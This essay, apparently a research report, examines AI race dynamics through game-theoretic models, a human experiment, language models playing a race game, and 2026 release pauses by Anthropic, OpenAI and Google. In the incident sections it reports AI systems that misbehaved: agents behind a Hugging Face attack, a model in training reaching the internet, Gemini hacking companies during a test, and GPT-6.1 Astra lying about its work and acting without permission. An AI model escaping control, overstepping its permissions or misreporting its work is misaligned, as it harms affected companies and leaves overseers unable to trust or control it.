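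None of these numbers is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain an assumed speed. It also leaves out customer income during the takeoff period, which companies with fixed chip bills could hardly ignore for 69 months. In the model, slowing down helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan finds that without that progress, even a common rule would not slow anyone.

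### An experiment with 338 people

Real people may not behave like the firms in these games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. Their analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the opening round.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, and the unsafe move also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth far more than the payments from individual rounds. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had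 played unsafe multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses run afterwards, so they need confirmation.

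Most clearly, people responded to their rival's last move. When a player was level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. That would raise an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by 26% in one analysis (barely significant, p = 0.048) and by 21% in another (not significant). For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates were that a larger lead increased the odds of another.

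Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With a 10% maximum risk, the best strategy was to always play unsafe. At 60%, it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy. Real players followed these patterns much less consistently, and often played unsafe even at 90%. The simulation matched them best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so the match is only weak support for the theory.

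People tend to match a rival's move, which is roughly what Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreement requires. But the experiment cannot test their main mechanism, because an unsafe winner lost only its own earnings, so participants had no reason to fear a disaster caused by a reckless rival.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for five of the models were 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

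GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. The researchers grouped similar sequences and found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while the two Claude models fell almost entirely into two. In people, the rival's previous move best predicted unsafe play. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

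The effect of falling behind also depended on the instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers asked it to act as an executive with the highest of six levels of risk-taking, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

A language model may also choose a move without understanding the race. When the researchers tested this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues treat all their findings as exploratory. The results are a reason not to substitute language models for people in this kind of research, and they are weak evidence of how AI companies behave.

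### From players to companies

People often argue about AI races as if the conclusion were obvious, so game-theoretic models are useful for checking whether it follows from the assumptions. Competition doesn't always force profit-seeking firms to race, since Fudenberg and Koh describe conditions in which they would pace. But firms may not pace even when all of them would gain by it.

A game cannot show which of these conditions companies are in. Placing OpenAI and Anthropic in the table of hazards would require knowing the chance of disaster, how fast safety is progressing and how a lead affects profits. Nobody has measured the first two, and only the companies have good data on the third. The games also reduce capability to a single number, although a model can improve much faster at hacking than at biology.

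Companies also decide differently from the players in the experiment, who acted alone and took their risks within a short game. A developer has a board, investors, employees who may resign and regulators who may intervene. The experiment included none of these groups, which could restrain a developer or push it to go faster.

The similar results about the number of competitors are also less independent than they look, because Armstrong and colleagues, Qi and Gan all assume that the first firm to finish or release gains a special advantage. Under that assumption, extra rivals can be expected to make firms hurry, as they usually do in these models. If customers switched easily to whichever AI model was best that month, being first would be worth less and the effect would weaken.

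The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree about the danger, but AI companies do not. In the worked example, a firm that put the hazard at 0.1 would expect to gain by breaking any agreement to pace, no matter how strongly its rival believed it was 0.3. Better evidence about the danger could then restrain firms more than another promise would, if it showed that the hazard was high. If the evidence convinced both firms that the hazard was 0.1, both would race.

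## How has competition changed actual release decisions?

Since 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back models, usually for days or weeks, while rivals were launching theirs. The table lists the main cases and what a competitor did at about the same time.

| When | What the developer held back | For how long | What a competitor did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic: release of its first Claude | At least three months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
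| February 2025 | Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | Several were preparing launches |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | About two months | OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber a limited release |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August | Zhipu released GLM-5.3 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
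| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Google gave a limited group access to Gemini 4 Argon |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 |

### Anthropic's first Claude

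In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a new chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything its CEO, Dario Amodei, had seen. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that he kept it in internal safety testing, partly because he did not want to start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began despite Anthropic's delay.

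According to Time, the decision to delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". His plan could work only if no rival was about to release something similar, and a small start-up had little way of knowing whether one was. The delay did earn Anthropic the trust of many people in AI safety, who took it as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money.

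### Under pressure in early 2025

Days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that people might use the model to make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to present their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) and Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI* both take this account from Bloomberg, so neither independently confirms it.

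Amodei called the delay painful, though losing a week hurt Anthropic far less than losing months had in 2022. A bad result would have been a harder test of the company, because its policy would then have required stronger protections. If Anthropic could not install them at once, it would have had to weaken the model or postpone the launch further.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Its sources blamed pressure to release quickly, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. At least one evaluator had longer, as METR had about three weeks with o3 that month. OpenAI also adopted the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have responded differently to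 similar pressure, but the evidence is uneven. The account of Anthropic's response relies heavily on its own chief executive, and the account of OpenAI's on unnamed insiders.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

By August 2026 OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Astra's release began six days later.

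Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that month to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 during the supposed lull.

OpenAI stopped work again after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September. The pause lasted 11 days, ending on 1 October if it began on the day of the incident, or between 2 and 8 October if it began the following week, as Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. OpenAI had said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. In November it said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but it gave no figure.

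OpenAI continued to launch products after the incident. Freedom Bunker reports that on 22 September, two days after the model got out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was more persistent than its predecessor but did worse on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi, the training pause did not cover the model.

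Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the model anyway, since Opus 5.5 had come out six days earlier and Zvi thought Anthropic now had a clear edge at the high end. But a company interested only in profit might also have decided against release, because an agent that lies about its work is a poor product. Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

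OpenAI also kept much of what it had built. It hoped to train future GPT-6 models from the same base model, and it released Astra 6.2 in November. The cancellation therefore removed one upgrade from a series with very short gaps between models.

### Anthropic's two holds in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes a hold on releases and, separately, a six-week delay to the start of pretraining for a future model. According to the essay, the delay is meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Johnson opens by mistakenly treating the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model.

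Amodei writes of the other hold that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)". The pause will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which the company found were not yet good enough for more capable models. He gives no end date.

This wording still allows Anthropic to offer a new model to selected customers and to keep its existing models on sale. The essay also gives no start date for the hold. Fable 5.2 went on general release on 9 November, three weeks earlier, so the hold either began after that or did not cover that model.

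Amodei calls the pretraining delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would equal almost half of it. Anthropic would lose that much only if its rivals kept working at full speed and it gained nothing from the extra time.

### Releases that went ahead

Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 followed 48 days later. The median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases in early 2026 was 49 days, so customers would hardly have noticed a change of pace. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Anthropic's prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier.

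Google sped up its releases, putting out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

Chinese developers published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month of 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index model ranking. Freedom Bunker, which collects these figures, is hostile to Amodei's plan. A small gap on one index also doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. Still, an American company that slowed down could expect Chinese competitors to keep releasing models.

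Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. He also pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, instead said he agreed with Amodei.

Release dates are a poor measure of whether developers have slowed their research, because a model that reached customers in November may have started training months earlier. If a developer delayed a training run until January, the effect would appear in releases well after that.

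### Why did the companies slow down?

OpenAI's pauses came soon after incidents. It announced the August pause about four weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and the September pause within about a week of its model reaching the internet. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay to pretraining. But in September he said the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing contribution to its own development had convinced him that the industry must slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that he admitted to similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic.

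Incidents don't always lead to a slowdown. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May. Google still began its Gemini 4 releases in mid-October, about four weeks after the disclosure.

A comfortable lead would make it easier for a developer to delay a release. In September Zvi suggested that Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back its next Opus or Mythos model until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic instead released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 six weeks later. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker claims the opposite, that Anthropic had fallen behind schedule and wanted the law to make competitors wait while it caught up. Public rankings can't show whether Anthropic was ahead, because they leave out the companies' strongest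 internal models.

Cost may also have kept Mythos Preview from the public in April. A comment reproduced in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes Anthropic saying that the model was very expensive to run and that the company was working to make it more efficient before any general release. Anthropic could have needed both better filters and lower costs, and it had a commercial reason to wait for lower costs.

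Legal exposure explains these decisions less well. On 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. By then OpenAI had paused training, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the same day, so the request probably caused neither decision. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* links to news of another lawsuit seeking to stop AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. That suit could worry all five companies, so it doesn't explain why Google moved faster than Anthropic.

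Government pressure can stop a release, as it did when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June. The pause had lasted seven days when the newsletter *AI #173: AI Pauses* covered it. The administration wanted Anthropic to close off a way around the model's safeguards, but the newsletter argued that Anthropic could not do so without broadly removing Fable's ability to write code. Anthropic did not choose the pause, so it provides little evidence about whether the company would stop on its own.

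### Was it for the stock market?

Anthropic listed on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted similar timing in June, when the company called for an industry-wide slowdown days after reportedly filing confidential papers for its listing. Tech Trenches lists a longer series of warnings that came close to a product launch or financing event, but concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them that way. Anthropic had so many launches and financing events in 2026 that almost any warning would have been close to one.

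Anthropic's share listing may explain why it announced the delay better than why it chose to delay. The company had decided on the delay by 26 October, when it published its prospectus, and it included the delay among the risks to investors. Disclosing it as a risk was unlikely to raise the share price.

By the end of November, Anthropic had several reasons to talk about its pause. Its shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). It also faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Democrats were about to take over Congress (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), so it was a good moment to propose legislation.

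Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, closing at $106.45, so investors evidently did not panic about the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

People were arguing about Anthropic's sincerity before its listing. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed. After many years of covering companies, he judged that people like Clark and Amodei were sincere. A reporter's impression is weak evidence, but the early delays support it, since Anthropic gave up a chance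 at fame and fortune in 2022 and risked unsettling a funding round in 2025.

Sincere concern and self-interest can also lead to the same decision, such as protecting a model's weights against theft. Amodei relies on other companies' self-interest in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

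Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier so that other developers will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes them to build more capable models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes this mechanism but thinks the drawback is serious. Amodei acknowledges the tension and accepts that a company can have some influence without being in the lead. Zvi concludes that if even the best safety practices are inadequate, spreading them does not justify intensifying the capability race.

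### Can anyone check a delayed start?

Outsiders never saw the original November date for pretraining, and they won't see when pretraining begins. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic is therefore the only source for both the plan and the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough to continue. In principle, a company could invent an early date and then announce a postponement.

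The prospectus makes this less likely. It said that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to strengthen protection against theft of its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal liability, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

The prospectus confirms only part of the essay's account. It describes a delay of "more than a month", which could be shorter than the essay's six weeks, and it gives security as the reason, while the essay adds alignment. Legal liability for the prospectus also doesn't show investors what would have happened without the delay. If chips had arrived late or the design wasn't ready, the company might have lost several weeks anyway, and a safety delay over the same period would have set it back little further.

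An embedded evaluator could check most of this by comparing the training schedule as it stood before the decision with the date the run starts. METR has staff inside Anthropic and can publish without Anthropic's approval, so such a check might be possible in January.

### Do leaders pause while followers race?

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm with a small lead may slow down for a while even though its rival will not. Anthropic's first Claude fits this fairly well. The company held back a model it thought was exceptionally powerful, and a competitor launched a similar one. The autumn of 2026 fits in part, because Google and the Chinese developers kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed its next training run.

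OpenAI's decisions in September are harder to reconcile with the prediction. If Zvi was right that Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI was a follower when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have cancelled the model to protect its own business, a motive the prediction leaves out. Selling an agent that deceives customers, or continuing to train one that escapes, is unprofitable even for a company that trails a rival.

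The clearest sign of competition's influence may be that Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model helps build its successors, but asks Congress to make every company wait roughly four to six times as long. UNN attributes the shorter wait to investors' demands for fast releases. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer, so some of the difference could be ordinary caution about an untested rule. Still, the theory would predict this difference, since a company loses less of its position under a common rule than by pausing alone.

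Competition also affects how employees see their choices. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped. They believe that if a company stops, less conscientious ones will take its place, but if it continues, it may help cause enormous harm. This belief can keep a race going even when rivals would be willing to slow down.

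### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed it. In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for coordinated limits on the pace of progress. He said that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could considerably reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

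Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Altman and Musk both said they agreed. The firm commitments were narrower. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, the one step Anthropic had committed to on its own. Infobae observes that evaluators let others see what a company is doing but do not slow it down. By late October, Anthropic had gone beyond that promise by deciding to delay pretraining.

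Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Zvi reports that they hope to establish it by early 2027. It could give the companies common tests, but these would slow a developer only if it had to stop when its model failed them.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for shared capability thresholds would include such a requirement. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, its proposed measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal also gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the limits written into law.

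Without checks or penalties, developers could secretly race despite such an agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh describe, and no one could rule this out from OpenAI's self-reported figures.

### Would an agreement be a cartel?

American antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. A shared limit on AI development could look very much like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges the problem and wants the government to grant an exemption so that companies can discuss safety standards and the pace of progress.

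Each company can slow down on its own without an exemption. Zvi suggested that Anthropic do this by holding back its next models, and he advised the company not to announce it, for legal reasons. But silent restraint is a weak basis for cooperation, because a rival might mistake it for a technical problem and would have no promise to rely on.

Zvi also thinks companies avoid the antitrust problem when they act in response to a law or a lawsuit. That is a reason for developers to prefer legislation even when they could agree among themselves. OpenAI responded to Florida's request by saying it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry, which would bind its rivals too.

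Critics who think AI laws would protect the leading companies say a voluntary agreement would do the same. Zuckerberg's remark about a cartel was one example. The financial commentator Ed Dowd called the September plan "House Monopoly", because open-source rivals would have to meet standards designed around the leading labs.

But a cartel needs control over most of the supply. Chinese open-weight models cost up to 30 times less than American ones, according to Freedom Bunker, so three American companies would struggle to raise prices for ordinary work by slowing down together. They would have more power over customers who need the strongest models. Competition also limits how much the agreement could improve safety, because outsiders could keep advancing while the members waited. An agreement broad enough to slow the whole frontier would most need outside supervision, because it could also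 work as a cartel.

The risk to competition depends on what the companies agree to do. A common test for hacking ability that any developer can use restricts competition very little, but a joint decision about when each member may train its next model restricts it a great deal, even if the motive is safety. SAFA's planned founders do not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. If customers or regulators began to require SAFA's approval, other developers would have to pass a test designed by three of their competitors.
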